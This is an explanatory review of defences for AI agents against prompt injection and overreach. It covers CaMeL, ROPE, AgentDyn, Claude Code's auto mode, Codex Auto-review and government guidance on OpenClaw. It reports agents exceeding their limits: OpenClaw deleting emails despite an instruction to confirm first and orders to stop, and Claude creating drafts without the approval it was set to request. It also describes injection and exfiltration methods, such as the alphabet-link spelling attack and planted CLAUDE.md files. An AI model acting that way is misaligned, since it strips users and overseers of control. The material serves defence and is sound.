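This flexibility creates a risk, because the model that updates the rules reads text an attacker may have written. When Ma and colleagues used attacks tuned against each defence, more than 12% got past Progent with two of the models they tested. Rules about calls also fail to stop attacks that use an expected call, such as the overpaid refund in Zhang and colleagues' marketplace. A check that tracked where the amount came from could in principle catch this, if somebody had written a rule that only the order record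 may set the amount.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's designers reported that it effectively solved AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers had used to test most of these defences. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) questions how much that result shows about real work. It reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. On the other 91, a defence can look both secure and useful just by holding the agent to its first plan.

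AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each requires the agent to plan as it goes and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. The researchers combined these tasks with 28 injected goals to make 560 attack cases.

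The table shows results for three commercial models. Utility is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack. DRIFT is a system that makes a plan in advance but allows departures that pass a second check.

| Defence | Utility, GPT-4o | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Utility, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% | 60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
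| Progent | 7% | 25% | 13% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 37% | 33% | 1–3% |

CaMeL completed nothing because its planner has to write the program before the agent has seen any of the information that determines the next steps. Its perfect security score is worth little here because an agent that does nothing can't do harm. Progent had more than 30 tools to choose from and often got the permissions slightly wrong, and the errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly every useful tool.

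CaMeL may still be useful in an office despite these results. Every AgentDyn task needs replanning, so a design without replanning was bound to do very badly. On AgentDojo, where few tasks need it, Li and colleagues say that CaMeL keeps attack success near zero and utility high. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so that they wouldn't stop halfway. A system that could have completed a task after asking one question therefore got no credit for it.

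How much a company would lose by limiting its agents depends on how often they have to take directions from outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to need this rarely, while AgentDyn describes it as common and becoming more so. Neither paper measures it in real use. An assistant can summarise a supplier's message without changing its plan, but it has to change its plan to pay a bill according to the instructions printed on it, which is an ordinary request.

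Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did better on this benchmark than any of the designs. It completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks against it succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that training may be the more practical defence. But Llama 3.3, the ordinary version of the model, completed only 10% of the tasks, so the training must have improved more than security. The attacks also used a widely known template that the researchers admit is weak against the latest models. Even for a known attack, a 9% success rate is high if the agent can pay bills.

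### Who writes the policies

These designs also require someone to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. CaMeL's designers say that users have to write and maintain security policies. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval until people agree to everything. Willison is nervous about any system that needs its users to think about policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud.

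A developer could write one policy for everybody. Michael and Roesner, who surveyed 21 permission systems, note that CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies in their design. This spares the user the work, but it can't reflect that one employee may send contracts to suppliers and another may not. A later system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives users some influence over the policy. By the summer of 2026, nobody had done the same for CaMeL.

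Willison hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. An employee might then only have to mark a few contacts as trusted, although she could still mark the wrong ones.

### ROPE and the use of verified senders

ROPE addresses the problem of lost utility by trying to protect the agent without fixing its plan or hiding text from it. Ma and colleagues start from the fact that computer systems can already establish where much of their data came from. For example, an attacker can claim any name in the body of an email, but can't send it from somebody else's verified address if the system checks senders properly.

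Before anyone uses the agent, its developers list every tool that changes something or sends data out. For each tool, they mark the parameters that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and give each one a default rule. ROPE then handles a task in three steps:

1. A language model called the router reads only trusted information, mainly the user's request. It notes which sources the user named and adjusts the rules for this task.
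2. The agent works as usual. Ordinary software records where each text came from and accepts three kinds of source: the user's own request and identity, verified content from somebody the user named, and the user's own records.
3. Before each call that changes something, another piece of ordinary software checks the sensitive parameters.

Let *xₚ* be the value that the agent proposes for parameter *p* of tool *f*, and let π(*f*, *p*) be the rule for that parameter in this task. At step *t*, the call goes through only if

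*xₚ* ∈ Admₜ(π(*f*, *p*)) for every sensitive parameter *p*,

where Admₜ is the set of values that the rule accepts, given what the agent has read so far. For a rule about origin, a value is in this set only if it appears whole in a text from an accepted source. The address evil.com would not pass just because a trusted text contained notevil.com.

When the employee asks for a summary, the rule for email recipients can require that the address come from her request. The assistant may try to follow the supplier's instruction, but the outside address isn't in her request, so the check fails. If she had asked the assistant to send something to the address in the supplier's email, ROPE could accept that address once the system had verified the sender.

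On AgentDyn, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. It completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Three of ROPE's five creators also helped build AgentDyn, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

Adapting the rules to each request accounts for much of the gain. When the researchers required every sensitive value to come from the request, task completion fell to 18.3%. When they accepted values from any source, task completion was 35.0%, but 30.6% of attacks succeeded. Fixed default rules stopped every attack and allowed 25.0% of the tasks.

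ROPE also reduces the labour of writing policies, at least for developers. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the default rules from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. The same model served as the router. With three cheaper routers, completion fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded. Developers can forbid the router to loosen the default rules. Doing so stopped all the attacks but reduced completion to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

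ROPE still prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to get a bill from an electricity company's website and pay it by following the instructions in the bill. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE treats a downloaded document as something an attacker could have written, so it blocked the payment. In tests without any attack, 215 of 411 tasks failed. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of them, and in 83 of those 96 the correct value existed only in text that an attacker could have written. Most of the other failures also happened without a defence.

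### What the guarantees cover

Ma and colleagues prove two properties of ROPE. If a rule restricts a parameter by origin, a value found only in attacker-written text can never reach it. And if an attacker rewords the injected text, the decision about any given value stays the same. The wording can still change which calls the agent attempts. The proofs depend on three assumptions:

- The system's information about origin is true. If an email carries a verified sender's stamp, that sender wrote it.
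- The user's records stay clean. Otherwise an attacker could get the agent to save a false payee today and pay that payee tomorrow. ROPE therefore checks a value that the agent writes into a record at least as strictly as any later use of it. If the records are clean at the start, each permitted write then keeps them clean.
- The developers' list includes every tool and parameter that can do harm.

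The researchers also assume that the user's request is genuine and that no tool or tool description is malicious, so ROPE's guarantees don't cover tool poisoning. An AGENTS.md file planted in a trusted folder would be a problem for any of these designs whose developers treated such files as trusted instructions.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only where a value came from, not whether the agent should use it. An attacker might still steer the agent towards the wrong one of two trusted suppliers. ROPE also leaves some parameters open, such as the text of an email, because the agent has to write them. Amounts that the agent calculates are also hard to check, because they may not appear in any source.

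These limits account for all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE with the standard attack template. In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user without calling a tool. In 21, the harmful content went through a channel the user had approved. For example, the agent sent a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

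CaMeL's protection has similar limits. Its fixed program keeps untrusted text from adding or reordering tool calls, and its policies control which values those calls may use. Untrusted text can still cause a false summary or influence the wording of an email that the policies allow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the model reading this text could also hide private information in a draft using invisible characters. It can only hide information the program has given it, so giving it less information limits what an attacker can steal.

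The assumption of a complete list is perhaps the hardest to satisfy in practice. Willison has collected cases in which fixed rules worked as written but missed a way out:

- Salesforce let its agent's interface load images only from approved domains. The registration of one of them had expired, so researchers bought it and received customer data there.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to an approved list of addresses, which included Anthropic's own service. Researchers at PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there with an attacker's account key.
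- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could leak data when the user opened them.

In July 2026, Willison described a subtler case. Claude's chat product could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This prevented an attacker from having it build an address out of private data. But Ayush Paul made a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, which blocks useful links as well as harmful ones.

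## The case for checking each action, by a person or automatically

The right permission depends on the user and the situation. A rule that keeps the contract inside the company stops the employee from sending it to a new lawyer when she wants to. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is wrong for a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, and also for one who never wants an agent to share her passport.

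Supporters of the third approach therefore want each action judged when the agent proposes it, but they disagree about who should judge. Some want the user to decide, either on the spot or through rules she sets in advance, because only she knows what she meant. Others want a second model to decide, because people who answer the same question all day stop reading it.

### Prompts and standing rules

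A permission prompt requires a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. If the employee's assistant proposes to email the contract, the harness shows her the recipient and the attachment, and the email is sent only if she approves. Because the prompt doesn't depend on recognising an attack, it can also stop overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not an attacker is involved.

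A person asked to approve an action has to understand the question, though. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people without a software background must judge consequences, such as spending or deleting, from technical tool names that don't describe them.

A permission rule settles the question in advance. It is a standing instruction, enforced by software, to allow, ask about or refuse a kind of action. A programmer might let her agent run the project's tests freely, require a prompt before it publishes code, and forbid it to delete anything outside the project. Rules like these suit people who think in commands and folders. Yan built a version for everyone else:

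1. A program sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the agent discovers a tool, the program passes the tool's name, description and input format to a language model.
2. The model labels the tool by its consequences, such as sending something, spending money or reading financial data. The program stores the labels.
3. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence.
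4. When the agent calls a tool, the program applies the strictest rule that matches. If no rule matches, or the model was unsure of the label, it asks the user.

One rule can then cover tools from many companies. But the labels describe what a tool can do in general, so a rule about sending applies equally to a note to a colleague and a contract to a stranger. A dishonest server operator could also get a harmless label for a tool by describing it misleadingly. Participants in Yan's study chose "ask" for most of their rules, even though it only postpones the decision.

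### The agent that was told to confirm first

In February 2026, Summer Yue's AI agent deleted more than 200 of her emails. Fortune (2026) identifies Yue as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". According to TechBriefly (2026), she had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but started deleting emails when she connected her larger, real inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it by instant message to stop. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

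Nobody attacked the agent, and the instruction was clear. But the instruction was only text in the prompt, so it worked only as long as the model followed it. The size of the inbox may have mattered, because a harness that condenses a long prompt can leave things out. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how Claude Code can lose a limit that the user states in conversation this way. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to add a deny rule.

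If Yue had been able to put an "ask" rule on the tool that deletes mail, the harness would have held the first deletion until she answered, regardless of what the model had forgotten. If her orders to stop reached the agent only as more text, they depended on the model following them, as her original instruction had. A stop button that halts the harness works regardless of what the model does.

Like OpenClaw's deny lists, Claude Code's command rules can cover one command but miss another with the same effect. An "ask" rule on Yue's mail tool would have given little protection if her agent could also write a script that deletes mail.

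### Why developers want a second model to decide

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, argues that frequent approval prompts can make an agent less safe and describes three ways this happens in Codex. Some users switch to Full Access mode, where the software on their computer enforces no limits. Others write rules that allow almost anything. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. The rest keep answering prompts, but sometimes approve commands they don't understand or are too tired to read.

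Anthropic makes the same case in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone doesn't prove this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval.

In automatic review, a second model, rather than a person, allows or blocks each action. Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping this reviewer separate from the agent because training pushes the agent to finish its task, so it may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle to get past. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether the action should run.

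### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to the online guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of its agents' misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without knowing whose it was. Auto mode is meant to catch agents that take too much initiative or make honest mistakes, as well as prompt injection.

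It has one check for what the agent reads and another for what it does:

1. When a tool returns a result, a probe scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the probe finds one, the software adds a warning before the agent reads the result.
2. When the agent proposes an action, the user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
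3. Most file reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, since they change nothing or are easy to undo.
4. A classifier, which is itself a language model, reviews nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

At launch, the classifier worked in two stages. It first gave a bare yes or no and leaned towards blocking, then reasoned at length only about the actions it had flagged. This saved time and money on routine commands and cut the share of harmless actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, though it also let through more of the dangerous ones.

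The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own plan, and the tool results because an attacker's text would arrive in them. If the employee's assistant had such a check, the classifier would receive her request for a summary and a proposed email with the contract attached. It would not receive the supplier's message, so nothing in that message could directly influence its decision.

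Because of this separation, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. The separation is also incomplete, because the classifier now receives the project's CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions. An attacker who plants such a file may therefore be able to influence both the agent and its reviewer.

### What counts as the user's consent

For many actions, the classifier has to decide whether the user agreed. Anthropic instructs it to look for consent to the particular action, because a user might refuse an action that serves her goal. For example, force-pushing can overwrite shared code. If the user writes "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the classifier still blocks it. If she names the branch, her approval covers one force-push unless she says it applies to later ones too.

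The classifier also has trouble judging consent. In most of the dangerous actions Anthropic examined that the launch version had let through, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one kind of case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. These failures are good evidence for those who want the person to decide, since she would have known what she meant.

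Anthropic designed the classifier to block some actions even if the user consents to them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Companies can add their own prohibitions of this kind.

Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest allow rules. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, would let the commands most capable of damage skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one test command, still apply, and the broad rules return when the user switches to another mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

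After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. She can't change either number. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, whether from eagerness or because an attacker has redirected it. In an unattended run, there is usually no one to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run at the limit. In later versions, it still blocks the action but lets the agent carry on.

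### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic presents it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks and recommends using it in isolated environments. The company conceded at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

Its rollout as a default followed within months:

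- On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August.
- On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. Administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before the default changed for them.
- The documentation for later versions of Claude Code lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Organisations with settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

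By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with a typical user instead of a careful one, and auto mode did better in Anthropic's own tests. That is the right comparison for a default, because a default mostly affects people who never change it. People who read prompts carefully can switch back, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more code changes than others. Early adopters may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

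### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands, but can't use the network. It has to request approval for anything outside these limits. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits don't change.

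Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720. These numbers depend heavily on how much the sandbox permits, and a tighter one would send more actions to the reviewer.

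Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs as well as the user's messages, and it can look things up. This lets it check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's classifier can't do, but it also means an attacker's text may reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, though not necessarily through such text.

Codex ends its current turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override the refusal.

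Anything the sandbox allows goes unreviewed, including a bad edit to a file in the chosen folder. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or write a request that looks harmless. They don't expect such systems to ever offer deterministic guarantees. OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to make automatic review standard. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists the user as the default reviewer, and Michael and Roesner found automatic review off by default when they tested it in May and June 2026.

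### What administrators can settle for everyone

If an employee can turn every check off, the company's protection depends on her choices. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't override. An administrator can use requirements to:

- make automatic review compulsory, or let users choose between it and manual approval
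- describe in ordinary language which destinations the company trusts and what the reviewer should refuse
- forbid certain commands or require approval for them
- block Codex from reading certain files, such as the folder that holds login keys
- limit Codex to approved MCP servers.

A company's command rules can only make Codex stricter. If an employee's rule allows a command that the company's rule forbids, the company's rule applies. OpenAI runs Codex internally with a compulsory sandbox, Auto-review and a list of expected network destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations.

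If Codex can't download its requirements from the internet and has no valid stored copy, it starts without them. An administrator can avoid relying on the download by also installing a requirements file on each computer. Claude Code, by contrast, blocks an individual action when its reviewer returns no verdict.

Claude Code's administrators can also set the starting mode, turn auto mode off, or tell the classifier which code repositories and services belong to the company. By default the classifier treats most external resources as untrusted, so without this information it may block routine work.

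### What 21 proposals and five products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that give each user her own permissions. They compared how the user specifies a policy, how the system turns that policy into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. The table shows how many systems use each approach. A system can use more than one, and the table omits a few approaches that only one system uses.

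| Step | Approach | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | The user writes in plain language | 6 |
| | The user picks from fixed options, such as "always" or "never" | 5 |
| | The user specifies nothing | 5 |
| | The user labels data as private or public | 3 |
| | The user writes structured rules or code | 3 |
| Derive | The system uses the policy exactly as the user set it | 9 |
| | A model predicts the policy from the request or context | 7 |
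| | A model translates the user's policy into rules | 4 |
| | Ordinary software translates it | 2 |
| Enforce | Ordinary software checks each action | 12 |
| | A model checks actions or writes the code that does | 7 |
| | The user decides as the agent works | 3 |

Twelve of these systems are designed to keep the user's effort low, eleven use policies written in a formal language with an exact meaning, and twelve enforce policies deterministically. Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three aims.

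The aims conflict. Suppose the employee writes "don't share anything confidential with suppliers". That is easy to write, but ordinary software can't enforce it until someone defines "confidential" and lists the suppliers. Doing that herself takes more work. If a model does it for her, the result may not match what she meant, and the software will then enforce the mistake every time.

Michael and Roesner consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest to meeting all three aims. AC4A accepts plain language or a choice of options, but it has no concrete formal definition of its rules, and it leaves enforcement to code from each tool's provider. That code may itself use a model. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and strict enforcement but asks the user to make many decisions. The survey's own lists put FORGE under all three aims, so saying that no system meets them all may be slightly too strong. However,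 FORGE still needs a model to turn the user's words into formal rules. Michael and Roesner think a system could fully combine all three.

They also found that nobody had formally verified the enforcement code, although it is a small part of an agent and therefore a practical place to start. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

In May and June 2026, the researchers also tried Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These products gave users more chances to change their minds than the proposals did, but they tended either to request approval constantly or to request it rarely and give users little control. ChatGPT's chat mode, for example, required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail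 there without requesting approval. The products had few exact rules for settling routine cases, so most decisions had to go to the user or a model.

Sometimes a product that was set to ask for approval didn't ask. The researchers set Claude's permission to create email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking them to approve it. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the only way to ensure that Claude didn't create one without approval was to block the tool entirely.

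The five products are closed and change quickly, so Michael and Roesner could observe only how they behaved at the time. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones stayed in the history and kept it. If an employee let the agent delete files in a folder for one afternoon's work and reopened that session weeks later, the agent could still delete files there.

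## The case for keeping agents away from sensitive access

Supporters of the fourth approach argue that until somebody proves that a protection against manipulation works, an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't also have broad access to private data or important systems. An old session that can still delete files, for example, does little harm if the folder contains nothing important. Careful configuration can reduce the risk, but they think it is too demanding for most people who install an agent.

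Security agencies, regulators and companies have issued similar warnings, many about OpenClaw and most between February and May 2026. Most of the warnings allow agents under certain conditions, such as running on a separate computer or doing only low-risk tasks, and few are bans.

### Calls to block agents entirely

In late 2025, analysts at Gartner, a technology advisory firm, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. The advice covers browsers with a built-in agent, such as OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's concerns, which include prompt injection, expensive purchasing mistakes and employees who have the browser complete their security training for them.

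Even this advice allows exceptions. Infosecurity Magazine describes the block as lasting until companies can manage the risks adequately. According to Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, a company can also assess the AI service behind a browser and block the browser if the service is too risky. If the company approves the browser, employees should know that the service may receive whatever they have open, and should keep highly sensitive data out of their tabs.

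China's government may have gone further by banning state institutions, state-owned enterprises and major banks from installing OpenClaw on office devices. Universitas Gadjah Mada's *OpenClaw usage surges, UGM expert warns of data security risks* (2026) mentions reports of such a ban, so the account is second-hand.

### Warnings that set conditions

The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February 2026 of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. An official answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cites the warning and notes that providers of models with high-impact capabilities must identify and reduce systemic risks, including those that may arise from extensive autonomy.

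A week later, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advised against running OpenClaw on any ordinary personal or company workstation. Microsoft says an organisation that decides it must evaluate the program should isolate it fully, monitor it continuously and be ready to rebuild it from scratch. It adds that the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy it. Microsoft also recommends its own security products for many of these steps, so it could make money from companies that go ahead.

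On 10 March, CNCERT, China's national cyber emergency response centre, issued an alert calling OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). That is too harsh for an ordinary installation, which accepted only local connections by default. However, China Daily also reports that the major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation, and those versions may have had different settings. The alert set conditions for using OpenClaw but didn't forbid it, according to CGTN (2026). *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) covers stricter guidelines that CNCERT and an industry association published on 22 March.

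The guidance with the widest scope is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance covers all agents built on language models and is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The six agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

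Singapore gives separate advice to individuals and organisations. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (28 May 2026) draws on *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, had published two weeks earlier.

| Guidance | Meant for | Where the agent may run | What it may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
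| Microsoft, 19 February | Mainly companies | A dedicated virtual machine or separate computer | Accounts made for it and non-sensitive data |
| CNCERT, 10 March | Everyone | An isolated environment, such as a container | No excessive system privileges |
| CNCERT and partner, 22 March | Individuals | A dedicated device, virtual machine or isolated container, not an everyday work computer | No sensitive personal data |
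| Six agencies, 1 May | Organisations | An environment isolated from other systems where possible | The minimum that each task needs |
| Singapore, 28 May | Individuals | A device without sensitive data | No passwords, financial records or personal information |
| Singapore, 28 May | Organisations | Outside mission-critical environments | No systems that handle sensitive data |

The six agencies allow agents to take actions that can't be reversed, but they require a person to approve high-impact actions first, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Singapore's list includes payments, changes to live systems and messages sent outside the organisation. Under that rule, the employee's assistant could prepare an email with the contract attached, but a person would have to approve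 sending it.

### Why the possible harm justifies waiting

An agent with sensitive access can cause permanent damage. Regularly rebuilding a compromised agent, as Microsoft advises, can restore the machine, but it can't retrieve a contract that has already reached a competitor. Nor can a patient change a leaked medical history the way they could change a stolen password. Permanent damage can also come from a request that looks routine. The six agencies describe an agent with permission to install security patches across a company. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the records that investigators would need.

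A simple calculation shows why the size of the loss matters so much. Let *v* be the value of the time an agent saves on a task, *p* the probability that an attack succeeds during the task, and *L* the loss if it does. Giving the agent access pays off only if

*v* > *pL*.

If an agent saves $5 on a task and has a one in a thousand chance of causing a loss, the possible loss has to stay below $5,000 for the agent to be worth using. Access to a shopping list may meet that condition, but access to a company's contracts may not. Nobody knows the real probability, and attackers can concentrate on the tasks where the possible loss is largest. An owner can learn how large the risk is by trying the agent on tasks where the damage is reversible. If the damage is irreversible, she may learn this only by suffering the loss, whereas waiting means giving up the time the agent would have saved.

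She may also fail to notice an attack, as the employee might with the supplier's message, so months without a visible problem are weak evidence that an agent is safe. Microsoft describes how an attacker who steals an agent's credentials can work through the same services as the agent, so the activity often looks like legitimate automation. The attacker may only need to change a scheduled task or permanently approve a tool to stay in control. The six agencies warn that logs can look normal in such cases because they record every action under the trusted agent's name.

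The loss can also fall on people who had no say in the settings, and the user can't accept that risk for them. If the employee's assistant leaks the contract, the supplier's prices become public too, although the supplier never agreed to let an agent read them. CNCERT warns that entire business systems in finance and energy could be paralyzed (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). A bank's customers would bear part of that loss, and they can't inspect the bank's agents.

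Responsibility is hard to assign after agents make a mistake. In another of the six agencies' examples, several agents together approve a payment or update a record incorrectly. Each agent handled only part of the work and the logs are scattered, so investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies want organisations to define legal accountability in advance, which would help settle who is liable but wouldn't undo the harm.

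### Conflicting advice on settings

Anyone who wants to configure an agent carefully has to choose between instructions that don't agree:

- CNCERT warns against keeping keys as plain text in environment variables. Zheng and colleagues tell non-technical users to put their keys in environment variables.
- CNCERT accepts containers as isolation. IMDA warns that a basic container may not isolate an agent enough, since containers share the core of the host's operating system and a program can escape from one.
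- The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells individuals to update OpenClaw promptly. Zheng and colleagues tell them to wait a few days unless the update fixes a security problem. Anyone who waits has to check each release for security fixes, and IMDA counted more than 100 releases by 27 April, about five months after OpenClaw first appeared.

Each instruction has a reason. For example, waiting to install a new release gives other people time to discover its faults, but old versions contain known flaws. A beginner probably can't weigh the two risks as an expert can.

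Some of the better protections also need equipment that few households have. IMDA recommends that an agent never hold real credentials. Instead, the agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a separate service replaces it with the real credential from a secure store and passes the request on. A manipulated agent then has no credential to leak, though it can still misuse whatever access the service gives it. A company with a security team can run such a service, but an individual will find it much easier to keep the agent away from her bank account.

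### Whether people will use agents anyway

Critics of bans reply that employees will use agents with or without permission. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. If an employee moves her work to a private laptop to avoid a ban, her company can't monitor the agent or limit its access.

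Warnings alone didn't stop adoption. By 19 April 2026, two months after the Dutch and Microsoft warnings, OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). But that figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of those users were breaking an employer's rule, so it is poor evidence about bans.

A company can also enforce a ban across the computers it manages. Microsoft published a search that lists every monitored device on which OpenClaw has run in the past 30 days, including under its two earlier names. The search can't find an agent on an employee's own laptop, but the company can block that laptop from connecting to its mail.

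Another option is to give staff an approved version of an agent. *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments*, from the automation company UiPath, describes a virtual machine with stricter settings that the company built for its staff instead of blocking OpenClaw. The security team can read the agent's logs. UiPath maintains that security and productivity don't conflict, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells automation.

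### How much usefulness isolation costs

IMDA disagrees with UiPath on this and calls the choice between safety and helpfulness an inherent trade-off, because a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be helpful. Krebs on Security observed in March that OpenClaw is most useful with complete access, and a post in Microsoft's technical community about hardening OpenClaw called this a security paradox. An assistant on a separate machine with a new, empty mailbox can't summarise the supplier's message unless the employee forwards it.

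How much users give up by restricting access depends on the task, however. IMDA's examples of everyday uses include compiling research from several websites, which needs no private data. Coordinating schedules needs a calendar but not the company's contracts. IMDA therefore recommends several agents with narrow roles over one with access to everything, so that a manipulated scheduling agent could expose meetings but not code. The employee would lose a single assistant that can connect all her information, which is why many users want one.

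### Comparing an agent with an employee

One objection to these warnings is that they set a standard of safety for agents that no office meets. Employees can also fall for a forged invoice or send a contract to the wrong address, so an agent that makes fewer such mistakes would reduce the risk even if it isn't perfectly safe.

Testing this would mean giving agents and people the same work and access, exposing them to the same attackers, and comparing their losses as well as their error rates. Neither Microsoft nor the six agencies make this comparison. Their guidance shows that agents can do serious harm, but not that they do more harm than the people they would replace.

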